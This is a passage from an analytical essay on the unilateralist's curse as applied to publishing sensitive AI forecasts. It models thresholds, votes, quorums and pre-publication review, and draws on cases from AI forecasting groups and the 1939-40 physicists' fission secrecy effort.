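| Threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Publish if one's own estimate is above 0 | 58% | almost 100% | 53% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that the tallest-decides rule nearly matches the threshold. That is generous, since the gap in these figures is 12 percentage points. Still, the tallest-decides rule does much better than letting the most optimistic forecaster decide, even though it ignores four of the five forecasters. The top two rules require communication, so the threshold is the best rule a forecaster can follow in private.

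Under the last of their rules, a forecaster publishes only if she judges that a majority of the people able to publish would favour publication. If everyone predicted the others' views correctly, this would work as well as holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues argue that it should help even with some errors, provided that the most optimistic forecasters realise they are unusually optimistic.

Imagining how the group would vote on publication helps only if a forecaster has outside information about the others' estimates. Suppose she estimates the value of publishing at +2 and knows nothing about anyone else's estimate. Her best guess is that the value is positive, so she should also expect most of the others to have positive estimates, and she concludes that the vote would pass. Anyone with a positive estimate would conclude the same, so the group again publishes whenever its highest estimate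 is positive. Overestimating how far others agree makes this problem worse, but it arises even for someone who reasons perfectly.

### Christiano's imagined vote

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued for publishing more about what language models can do. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times the costs, and considered whether ARC Evals (now METR) should act on such a guess. He accepted that small groups shouldn't act alone "contrary to consensus estimates of risk", but he believed that most researchers who think about AI safety favoured sharing. He thought the same might be true of most effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), although he expected them to be among the most sceptical. He said he would become more doubtful if he learned that a majority in some relevant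 community opposed sharing.

He deserves credit for asking the question and saying what would change his mind, but his answer is less convincing. He starts from consensus and ends with a majority, which is a much weaker standard. If 55% of safety researchers favour sharing and 45% think it dangerous, there is a majority but no consensus, and a group that took the risk of harm seriously might want to know why so many objected.

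It is also doubtful that the field as a whole is the right group to count. Bostrom and colleagues' rule counts the people able to publish. Only a few people had ARC Evals' transcripts and the details of its agents, so most safety researchers could not have published them. Christiano reported that the team, who did have this material, broadly sympathised with him but wanted a wider and more thorough discussion first. That sounds like a weaker mandate than the one he claimed from the field.

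There is good reason to count more people than the rule does, because those who think testing AI capabilities is dangerous are unlikely to join a group that does it, so a vote inside ARC Evals would probably lean towards sharing. Bostrom and colleagues raise the same worry about any vote that excludes people who never acquired the means to act because they disapproved of the action. (Whether those affected also have a right to be counted is a separate question, about power.) But outsiders had not seen the transcripts, and ARC Evals couldn't show them to thousands of people without publishing them. The 2013 version of the paper suggests imagining what outsiders would recommend if they knew the contents and no one else did. That is sensible, but it's even harder to work out than what outsiders think now, because someone who favours sharing test results in general may well object to sharing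 a particular transcript.

Christiano cited no survey to show what most safety researchers thought. His knowledge of the field is some evidence, but people tend to know others who agree with them. Suppose that only 40% of safety researchers favoured sharing, and that they were twice as likely as the rest to be among his contacts. Then 57% of his contacts would have favoured it, and he would have sincerely but wrongly reported that most researchers did. These figures are invented, but a bias of this size would not be unusual among someone's colleagues.

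The imagined vote was a weak check on his own judgement, because his main evidence for its result was his impression of people he knew. He may still have been right about the majority, and posting his argument on a forum was a reasonable way to find out.

### Measuring V, and the trouble with conditioning

A forecaster cannot use a threshold like 1.13 until she knows what one unit of V is. In the calculation, one unit is the typical size of a forecaster's error, and the threshold grows almost in proportion to that error. For two forecasters, with the spread of true values left at 1, the best threshold is 0.28 if errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 1.05 if they have a standard deviation of 2. So she needs to know how wrong she usually is about the effects of publishing, which she doesn't learn from experience. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the full calculation will usually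 be infeasible, partly because values in real cases seldom come as numbers that people can compare.

A cruder version may still be usable. Suppose again that estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs are typically off by a factor of three, and that true ratios vary by about as much around 1. The figures below are rough because they treat the logarithm of the ratio as if it were V, with one unit corresponding to a factor of three. If two people have the finding, a forecaster should publish only if the benefits look at least 1.8 times as large as the costs. The factor rises to 3 with four people and a little over 5 with ten. Christiano's guess of 5 to 10 would easily pass the test for four people, and most of that range would pass the test for ten. By this measure, his estimate was a better reason to share than his appeal to the majority.

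People also seem to be bad at the reasoning needed to set the threshold. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) revisits bidding experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In one design, winning was a sign that the item was worth less than it seemed. Fully rational bidders would have bid about 3.00, but the average bid was 3.78. Where winning carried no such information, the average bid was 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2.00. People could evidently work out a sensible bid, but they went wrong when they had to consider what winning implied about the item's value.

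*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more hopeful and cites research showing that firms bid impressively rationally in US federal auctions. But unlike forecasters, those firms risk their own money and find out what they bought. It seems safer to expect forecasters to behave like the people in the experiment unless somebody gives them a simple rule, such as tripling the benefits they require when about four groups have the finding.

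### When others ignore the rule

A careful forecaster may achieve little by holding back if nobody else does. If ten people have a finding worth −1 and nine of them publish whenever their own estimate of its value is above zero, there is a 79% chance that it comes out even if the tenth never publishes. If she acts like the rest, the chance is 82%, so her restraint lowers it by only three percentage points.

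She should still use a threshold, and a stricter one if others are careless, even though strictness then accomplishes less. Her decision matters only if the others hold back, and a careless colleague's decision to hold back is stronger evidence against publishing than a careful one's. A careful colleague, who uses the threshold, might have held back with an estimate of +0.4, but a careless one must have had an estimate below zero. In the two-person case, the best threshold with a careless colleague is therefore about 0.84 instead of 0.54.

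That argument works for someone who cares only about the common good. A forecaster who also wants credit gives something up by staying silent, and she may want some assurance that it is worth it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) analyses a similar problem in groups where any member can veto a proposal. A member who gives up a private gain s from vetoing receives a benefit b only if all the others refrain as well. If each of them refrains with probability q, giving up the veto pays when

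b × q^(N−1) ≥ s

Secrecy has the same structure, since a finding stays private only if everyone who has it stays silent. If the credit for publishing is worth half as much to a forecaster as keeping the secret, she needs to be at least 50% confident that a single colleague will stay silent before she does the same. With nine colleagues, she needs to be about 93% confident in each of them. Restraint in a large group is therefore fragile once people have something to gain by publishing, at least if they decide independently and cannot reassure one another.

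Distrust of others can even lower the threshold for acting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. In the model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to move first as its fear of a catastrophe grows. This mechanism differs from the unilateralist's curse, although the paper presents it as a formal version of it, because it depends on a low opinion of one's rivals and the curse can arise from honest errors alone. But a forecaster can do the same by rushing out a finding because somebody less responsible might release it badly. If several forecasters each consider themselves the most responsible, the finding will come out sooner than any of them wanted.

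Decision theory offers one reply to the worry about pointless restraint. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes what the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that someone playing a game like the prisoner's dilemma against a sufficiently similar opponent should cooperate, because that makes the opponent more likely to cooperate too. If a forecaster's colleagues have had the same training and read the same arguments, her decision to use a threshold is some evidence that they will use one as well. She can then treat her decision as a choice about what the whole group does. In a group of ten forecasters, the chance of publishing a finding worth −1 falls from 82% to 6% if they all use a threshold.

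Not everyone accepts this kind of reasoning, because her choice does not cause the others' choices. It also applies only to people who think as she does, which excludes a colleague who has never heard of the unilateralist's curse. With the same estimate of V, that colleague is more likely to publish than she is.

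## Consulting others before publication

A forecaster can apply a private threshold without consulting anyone, but for five forecasters this did less well than averaging their estimates or holding a real vote, both of which require them to talk to each other. Pre-publication consultation means showing a finding, or a description of it, to selected people before deciding whether and how to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues call sharing data and reasoning a first line of defence against the curse, but they note that the disclosure may itself be the act in dispute.

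### Averages and votes

If n equally good judges make independent estimates, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A forecaster who averages her own estimate of V, the value of publishing, with those of two advisers therefore cuts the standard deviation of her error from 1 to 0.58. If V is −1, her chance of publishing falls from 16% to 4%.

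She doesn't have to find everyone else who has the finding. Suppose ten forecasters have it, know nothing of one another, and each consult their own advisers. Each publishes if the average of the estimates she has gathered, including her own, is above zero. The table gives the results for a finding worth −1. (These percentages, and the later ones, are new calculations using Bostrom and colleagues' model.)

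| Advisers per forecaster | A given forecaster publishes | At least one of the ten publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 82% |
| 1 | 8% | 56% |
| 2 | 4% | 35% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 9 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Consulting others only helps a forecaster if their mistakes differ from hers. If her friends' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with hers and with each other's, asking two of them lowers her chance of publishing from 16% to 11%, and asking four lowers it to just under 10%. Asking one adviser whose errors are independent of hers lowers it to 8%. A forecaster who thinks publicity is harmless would therefore do better to ask one person who studies arms races than four who entered the field by the same route as she did.

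If people instead vote, and each votes for publication whenever their own estimate of V is above zero, the majority's result depends only on the median estimate. In the opening example, ten forecasters' estimates ran from −6 to +2, with an average of −2.8 and a median of −3, so either averaging or voting would have kept the finding private. If the tenth forecaster had put the value at +40, the average would have risen to +1 and the group would have published, but the median would have stayed at −3 and a vote would still have kept the finding private. Bostrom and colleagues like majority votes partly because outliers have so little effect on them, which also leaves nobody a reason to exaggerate.

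However, a vote ignores how much each person knows. The tenth forecaster might have said +40 because she alone had seen a rival's careless draft of the same finding, in which case the others ought to hear about it before they vote. But discussion can spread one person's mistake to everybody else, so it makes sense for people to write down their estimates first.

Forecasters also have to obey the result of a vote. Suppose four of five abide by the majority, but the fifth will publish whenever his own estimate is positive. The chance that a finding worth −1 gets published rises from 3% to 17%. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether such a person should have a vote, since he would influence what the others do without giving up any of his own freedom. Excluding him might encourage people to commit to the result in advance, but it would hardly change the 17%, because nearly all of that risk comes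 from his own decision.

### Vetoes and quorums

A cautious group might let every reviewer veto publication, but this can block beneficial findings. With five reviewers and a finding worth +1, each reviewer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 58%. This is the reversed curse. The chance is the same that at least one of five forecasters who can each publish alone will release a finding worth −1. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the reversed curse with a Norse myth in which the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he stays there because one giantess refuses.

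When any of the five reviewers can veto publication, a harmful finding worth −1 gets through only about once in 10,000 times. Reviewers can keep most of this protection and block the good finding much less often if each uses the threshold from the previous section in reverse, vetoing only when their estimate of V is below −1.13. They then block the good finding 8% of the time and let the harmful one through 5% of the time.

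Some rules fall between letting any one person publish and letting any one person veto publication, by requiring a minimum number of supporters. Suppose ten people have a finding, and they publish it only if at least k of them are in favour.

| Supporters required, out of ten | Harmful finding (V = −1) comes out | Good finding (V = +1) stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | about 1 in 100 million |
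| 2 | 49% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 3 | 20% | about 1 in 80,000 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 8 | about 1 in 80,000 | 20% |
| 10 | about 1 in 100 million | 82% |

The top row is Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, and the bottom row is a hierarchy in which every level has to approve a project. In the first two steps down from the top row, requiring a second supporter cuts the risk from the harmful finding by 33 percentage points, and requiring a third cuts it by another 28, with almost no loss of good findings.

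The number of supporters to require depends only weakly on how common harmful findings are and how bad they are. If V is either +1 or −1, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that publishing is good by 84/16, or about 5.3, and each vote against divides them by 5.3. When good and harmful findings are equally common, ten forecasters should require six supporters, which gives odds of 28 to 1 that publishing is good. If the harm would be 100 times the benefit, they should require seven. If only one sensitive finding in a hundred is harmful, four is enough. People who disagree strongly about the stakes could therefore still agree on a rule.

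Shared errors make a quorum less effective. If the ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the harmful finding is published 54% of the time when one supporter is enough and 24% of the time when the rule requires three. Requiring three also keeps the good finding private about 3% of the time, which is no longer negligible.

The group also has to choose its voters beforehand. A forecaster who can keep asking people until three are in favour will probably find three. If she asks thirty people about a finding worth −1, there is about an 88% chance that at least three will favour publishing it.

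### Asking without spreading the finding

Consulting colleagues to avoid the unilateralist's curse can create it if each of them is then free to publish. Suppose only one forecaster has a finding worth −1. If she decides alone, she publishes it 16% of the time. If she shows it to four colleagues and all five then feel free to act on their own judgement, the chance of publication rises to 58%.

The colleagues might instead promise to keep the secret and accept the group's average estimate. The average would favour publication only 1.3% of the time, but somebody might leak. If each adviser has a 1% chance of leaking, the total risk of disclosure is 5%. At just under 4% per adviser, it reaches 16%, the same as if she had decided alone.

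That limit is a little too strict, because she doesn't know that V is negative. Advisers can also talk her out of withholding something useful, and a leak of a useful finding does no harm. If V is equally likely to be +1 or −1, consulting four advisers is worth it as long as each has less than about an 8.5% chance of leaking. This still rules out sending a draft to everyone who might have a view.

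She could describe the finding in the abstract, such as by asking what would happen if someone showed that AI progress was much faster than people thought. The advisers would know less and make larger errors. If their errors were typically twice as large, four of them would be as useful as one adviser who had seen the finding. Sometimes this is the better option, since people who never saw the chart can't leak it. But her question might reveal the direction of the result, and a colleague who knows what she works on could guess the rest.

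Forecasters can consult others more safely before they have a result, because there is nothing yet to reveal. A forecaster who is about to measure a doubling time can ask advisers what they would want her to do if it turned out to be twelve months, six or three. She can't anticipate every kind of surprise, but trend analyses are unusually well suited to this approach because people know roughly what the answer will look like.

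A trusted intermediary can also help. Bostrom and colleagues report that, after two studies appeared in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen for such papers and seek outside advice on them. Because an editor sees work from many laboratories, they can learn that three of them have the same result without telling any of them about the others. AI forecasters who post on their own websites don't have an editor who can make these checks.

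An intermediary could enforce a quorum. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, analyses a contract for people who hold a controversial opinion but fear being the only one to voice it. An administrator collects signatures and publishes all the names together only once enough people have signed. Similarly, people with a sensitive finding could send it to an administrator with a vote on whether to publish, and the administrator would release it only if, say, three of them were in favour.

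The comparison is loose, because Cashman's threshold protects the signers from retaliation, whereas a forecasting quorum would protect everybody else from one forecaster's error. But some of his design problems would carry over. A dishonest administrator could collect submissions to leak them, so people need some trust in the administrator before they sign, though he notes that a cryptographic system could fill that role. He also considers keeping failed attempts secret, which would matter for forecasts because news that two forecasters had tried to release something would prompt rivals to look for it.

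Somebody would also have to decide which findings count as the same, such as whether a four-month doubling time for programming and a five-month one for cybersecurity are one sensitive finding or two. A forecaster who dislikes the outcome can also publish alone, unlike Cashman's signers, who gain from acting together.

### Three forecasts and their reviewers

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finished a draft report on when "transformative" AI (roughly, AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year) might arrive. She posted it on a forum and asked readers not to share it widely in a "low-bandwidth" way, such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's official view and that the report might contain errors.

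When a reader asked whether publishing such work might encourage unsafe AI research, she gave another reason for limiting the draft's circulation. She wasn't convinced the risks outweighed the benefits, but some of the people she had consulted in the AI safety community were more worried. They did not include her manager. Out of respect for their judgement, she posted the draft where specialists would see it and avoided anything that might spread it much further.

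This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, since Cotra kept her own view of the risks but let other people's views limit what she did. Her advisers were evidently worried about wide publicity, and she found a way to reduce it without keeping the analysis secret, a compromise that a yes-or-no vote would not have produced. Specialists could check the model and adjust its assumptions, while investors were less likely to come across a striking graph with no explanation.

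But any reader of the posted report could ignore the request and spread the graph. If a thousand people read it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting the graph, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Cotra guessed that very few people outside her community had heard of the report by the time she replied. If she was right, the compromise was working at that point, though a long technical document might have stayed obscure anyway.

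In 2022, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described its standing procedure for deciding whether to publish. Staff announced what they intended to publish, and any colleague could object. They then discussed the work and held it back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they asked trusted outsiders for advice. They shared some of the unpublished work privately, case by case. Epoch may have changed the procedure since.

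This design works well in the model because an objection leads to a discussion rather than blocking publication. With five staff, somebody would object to 58% of findings worth +1. Epoch would lose all of that 58% if any objection were a veto, but only 3% of findings worth +1 if an objection led to a majority vote. The drawback is some unnecessary meetings. Somebody would object to all but about 1 in 10,000 findings worth −1, so Epoch would publish almost nothing harmful without discussing it first.

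Sevilla, who thought that people in AI safety had become too cautious about such topics, recalled three in-depth discussions of particular publications, none of which led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three occasions when Epoch dropped a project or cut information from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a subject. So most of the restraint came before the formal stage, when staff chose what to work on and how to present it. That saves effort, but if one person drops a project without discussing it, colleagues have no chance to disagree.

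The three discussions might mean that Epoch's publications were harmless, or that colleagues who had chosen to work there held the same views about publishing. Outsiders would struggle to tell which. One forum user disliked the question about past decisions, arguing that an organisation with a secret project might have to lie in reply.

*AI 2027* had far more reviewers. About a hundred people commented on drafts, and Kokotajlo, its lead author, said they came from companies, nonprofits, universities and government. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, read a draft and liked it, according to Kokotajlo, and so did the policy writer Dean Ball, who expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did.

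Kokotajlo was replying to a climate scientist who worried about the scenario's effect on readers' mental health. The scientist suggested that work seeking this much publicity should first persuade a sample of experts, including critics, to vouch for it, or appear with their comments. Kokotajlo liked the idea of publishing critiques alongside future work. But he described the review as a source of feedback and a sign of the scenario's quality, and did not mention asking anyone whether to release it. He said his top priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly.

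Reviewing a forecast for accuracy does little about the curse, because it improves the finding without testing the estimate of V. It may even strengthen the effects of publication. Kokotajlo pointed out that approval from sceptics would make *AI 2027* harder to dismiss, and so might distress worried readers more. Similarly, if a scenario encourages a race, a better-reviewed version will probably encourage it more. Review by a hundred readers did not guarantee accuracy either, since outside critics later found faults in the timeline model.

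This review probably couldn't have stopped publication in any case. By the time a hundred people have read a draft, secrecy is nearly impossible, and the authors have spent months on the work. Authors should ask a handful of people near the start whether to publish, and can ask a wider group for corrections later.

### Nuclear fission and the attempt at silence

The fullest test of an agreement to keep quiet took place among physicists in 1939 and 1940. Weart reconstructed the story from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The central figure was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had realised in 1933 that a nuclear reaction might sustain itself if each particle that triggered it released two more. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading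 British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind.

The danger became real in January 1939, when physicists in New York learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If the splitting released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

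In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He said that physicists might need to stop publishing and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on uranium, but not secrecy. The French concluded that Szilard was speaking for himself. Weeks passed without a cable, so in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

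The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had already sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then tried to persuade Fermi to hold them back. Fermi, the most reluctant, believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority vote of those who had the finding and asked the journal to wait.

It came too late to include Paris. When the French paper appeared, Fermi said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the number that mattered. On 31 March his allies cabled a plan to the French. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

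The plan addressed several weaknesses of an agreement not to publish. Physicists gave up less by keeping quiet because the plan recorded their priority. Laboratories had a reason to join because members exchanged manuscripts, and those that stayed out would miss the others' results. John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone working on fission neutrons in touch with the group. Prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that physicists would keep such a secret.

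Joliot refused. He and his colleagues believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding for nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. One of them, Szilard, had a three-month guest appointment there and was paying for his research with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

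The French also thought the secret was already out. They cited an American news release from February about neutrons that a Washington group had detected. Those neutrons came from a side effect and could not sustain a chain reaction. A later release had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming this work. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. Weart's version is more convincing because he had the cables and interviewed a member of the French team.

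The French submitted their estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5) on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany two groups of scientists wrote separately to the authorities, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart writes that Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success".

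Fermi and the French both overestimated how many others had the finding. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, so that if they kept silent they would only lose the discovery to somebody else. But the groups at Columbia and in Paris were the only ones doing this kind of experiment. If either group had known that, it would have seen that its own restraint could make a large difference.

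### The American committee

The secrecy campaign resumed in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. Szilard held back a paper on how to build a reactor. At Columbia, Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, which made carbon suitable for slowing neutrons down in a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist there, eventually persuaded him to withhold it.

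German scientists later measured the same quantity incorrectly and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart says that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Keeping it secret also had a drawback, since British scientists too came to think carbon was an unlikely choice.

Louis Turner, at Princeton, worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that could also be split. He thought the idea too speculative to do any harm, but he sent his paper to Leo Szilard and asked whether to withhold it. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard recognised how valuable the idea could be and persuaded him to delay publication.

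Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published the first step of the same process in June 1940. They hadn't seen its connection with fission, so they had no reason to ask anybody. They failed to consider V, the value of publishing, rather than overestimating it, and the model leaves out this kind of error. People who don't suspect that a finding is sensitive won't consult anyone or apply a threshold.

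The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, to set up a review that didn't depend on authors' suspicions. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to him, and he circulated them among a committee of six physicists, which let harmless ones through and held others back. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. (It dates Breit's proposal to April, whereas Weart puts his plan around the beginning of June.)

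Breit's offer turned secrecy into a delay, which was easier for ambitious scientists to accept, though the delay still lasted for years. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement calling for the release of research withheld during the war, if this would not endanger national security.

### What the missing papers gave away

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded from this that the United States had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb, retold the story in The New York Review of Books in 1995, but he was not sure that the letter alone would have made a difference.

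Flerov's inference shows that a knowledgeable outsider can detect secret research from missing papers, but spies probably did more than the missing papers to start the Soviet programme. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

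The gap was visible because a busy field had suddenly stopped publishing. A regular publisher of AI trends would face the same problem. Suppose a group releases an estimate every quarter, misses 10% of quarters because of ordinary delays, and always withholds a result it considers dangerous. If outsiders think there is a 5% chance of such a result in any quarter, a missed release should raise that probability to 34%. If the group misses half its quarters anyway, the probability would rise only to about 10%. An organisation that might someday want to withhold a result therefore has a reason to publish irregularly or to routinely announce long delays.

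The physicists' secret was narrower than a forecaster's would be. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, says it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. Szilard wanted to hide particular measurements that people needed to build something, such as the number of neutrons and the behaviour of carbon. With AI timelines, the sensitive part is usually the general message that powerful systems may arrive soon, and withholding one more chart would not keep that secret.

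The measurements were also hard to repeat. The neutron experiment required a strong radioactive source and much ingenuity, whereas anyone with a laptop can fit a line to published benchmark scores. Theoretical work on fission was easier to use. Peierls had wondered whether to publish a 1940 paper on calculating the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, and Holloway says two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms. An AI forecast from public data is more like that paper than like Fermi's measurement, because readers who have the method can do the calculations themselves.

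The physicists also had a common enemy, yet many of them accepted the arrangement only after the defeat of France. Ernest Lawrence, of Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier. AI forecasters have not agreed on who should not see their work. The rival developers they might worry about often have better data than the forecasters do, and the officials and safety researchers they want to reach are in several countries.

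Measurements made inside AI companies are a closer match to the papers that Breit's six physicists reviewed. Few people have them, outsiders can't reproduce them, and someone can check each report before publication. However, Anthropic itself did the checking in METR's study of the company, whereas Breit's physicists came from several institutions and judged other people's papers.

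## Whether the argument licenses too much secrecy

Thresholds, votes and review committees lead forecasters to publish less than they would if each acted on their own judgement, so the unilateralist's curse is a convenient argument for anyone who wants someone else to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, notes that people on the forum tend to use it that way.

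### Lone actors in history

The post argues that people who defied everyone around them have done a great deal of good. Its examples are Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. People already have plenty of reasons to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of losing funding, promotion or their freedom. A general principle of conformity would add one more, so the post recommends that those who favour inaction argue from specific harms instead. It accepts that weapons technology calls for special caution, but says most people already understand this.

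Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2013. Their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called "embarrassing" for their argument. They left Galileo out of the 2016 version but still admitted that the world might be no better off if everybody had always followed the principle.

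A list of heroes is weak evidence, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme, so people remember them better. Suppose 100 people acted alone, and 90 of them did harm worth −1 each. History books would name the same ten successful people whether each did good worth +20, for a net total of +110, or +5, for a net total of −40.

Several of the examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone wants the common good. Schindler and Tubman were not overruling well-meaning colleagues, and a commenter on the post made a similar point about Galileo, whose opponents had different values. Semmelweis fits better, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but a hospital could have tried handwashing and stopped the next day if it did harm. Petrov is an odd choice for an argument against secrecy, because he declined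 to pass on an alarming finding.

Another commenter suggested that acting alone might be good for most of history and then suddenly stop being good, because new technologies can do permanent damage on a global scale. Someone replied that people in every age could have said the same. The argument may well hold for building powerful AI, but it is a weaker reason for caution about publishing a chart of AI progress, which can at most speed up development.

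### Luck, or one bias cancelling another

If acting alone has done more good than harm, Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to save their argument. The first is that the good results were luck. A gambler can win a foolish bet, and although repeated foolish bets should lose in the end, this holds only if the bets are independent. Perhaps the people who acted alone were in effect all making one big bet on science and innovation, which happened to succeed.

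The second explanation is that scholars used to be far too deferential for other reasons. The curse pushed them towards acting alone, which brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The 2016 version keeps only this explanation.

If the good record was luck, a forecaster should now follow the principle, just as the gambler should stop making foolish bets. But if the curse was offsetting too much conformity, following the principle could make things worse, unless the pressure to conform has since gone away.

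The model can show how much this matters. Suppose that five forecasters have a finding and can add the best threshold for five people, which is 1.13. Pressures that have nothing to do with V, the value of publishing, already make them reluctant or eager to publish, which works like raising or lowering the threshold they start from. The table gives their average payoff as a share of what they could achieve with perfect knowledge of V. (These figures, and the later ones based on the model, are new calculations.)

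| Existing pressure | Without extra caution | After adding the threshold of 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Eager to publish, by 0.5 | 32% | 76% |
| None | 53% | 83% |
| Reluctant, by 0.5 | 72% | 76% |
| Reluctant, by 1.13 | 83% | 54% |

Adding the full recommended threshold does no good if forecasters' existing reluctance is already at least about half that threshold. The forecasters in the bottom row were behaving ideally before they knew about the curse. After adding the threshold, they do about as badly as forecasters with no caution, and they withhold a finding worth +1 in 58% of cases instead of 5%.

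Bostrom and colleagues think that the bias against acting alone may now be weak or absent in science, which rewards originality. This seems right for an independent AI forecaster with a website. Nobody can stop her from publishing, a striking chart will bring her attention, and if she thinks time is short she may feel she has to hurry, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026.

An employee of an AI company, by contrast, could lose her job for publishing an internal result without permission, and her colleagues might never trust her again. The principle of conformity is therefore probably good advice for the analyst but poor advice for the employee, though nobody seems to have measured the pressures on either.

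Some forecasters who worry about AI risk have already held back work. Ajeya Cotra limited the circulation of her 2020 report out of respect for colleagues who were more worried than she was, and staff at Epoch AI dropped projects before anyone had objected. These may have been good decisions. But if a community shuns anybody who publishes over an objection, each member has something close to a veto, and the reversed curse becomes the greater danger.

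### Ellsberg and the choice of voters

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history that, according to Bostrom and colleagues, revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had clearance to read the documents, and presumably most of them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak them, he would have kept quiet.

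This is a serious problem for the principle, because a secret often protects the people who hold it. Suppose five officials have a finding worth +1, but each underestimates its value by 2 on average because disclosure would embarrass them. Each then favours disclosure only 16% of the time. A majority vote would approve it about 3% of the time. If any one of them can leak the finding, it comes out 58% of the time, so the rule that produces the curse among unbiased people protects the public here.

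Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he wants to, without consulting the others. Helping a group act together is good only if the group's goal is good.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include more people. Suppose two of the three people able to take some action favour it, but nearly all of the millions of others it would affect think it harmful. It seems wrong to count only the three. They consider including everyone the action would affect, or everyone competent enough to judge it. If outsiders would have voted for Ellsberg's leak, the principle no longer requires him to keep quiet.

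This rescues the principle in Ellsberg's case but makes it much harder to apply, because the answer may depend on who votes. For an AI forecast, there are at least three candidates:

- Forecasters understand the finding and its weaknesses. They also gain attention from publishing, and many of them learned to think about publicity from the same few sources.
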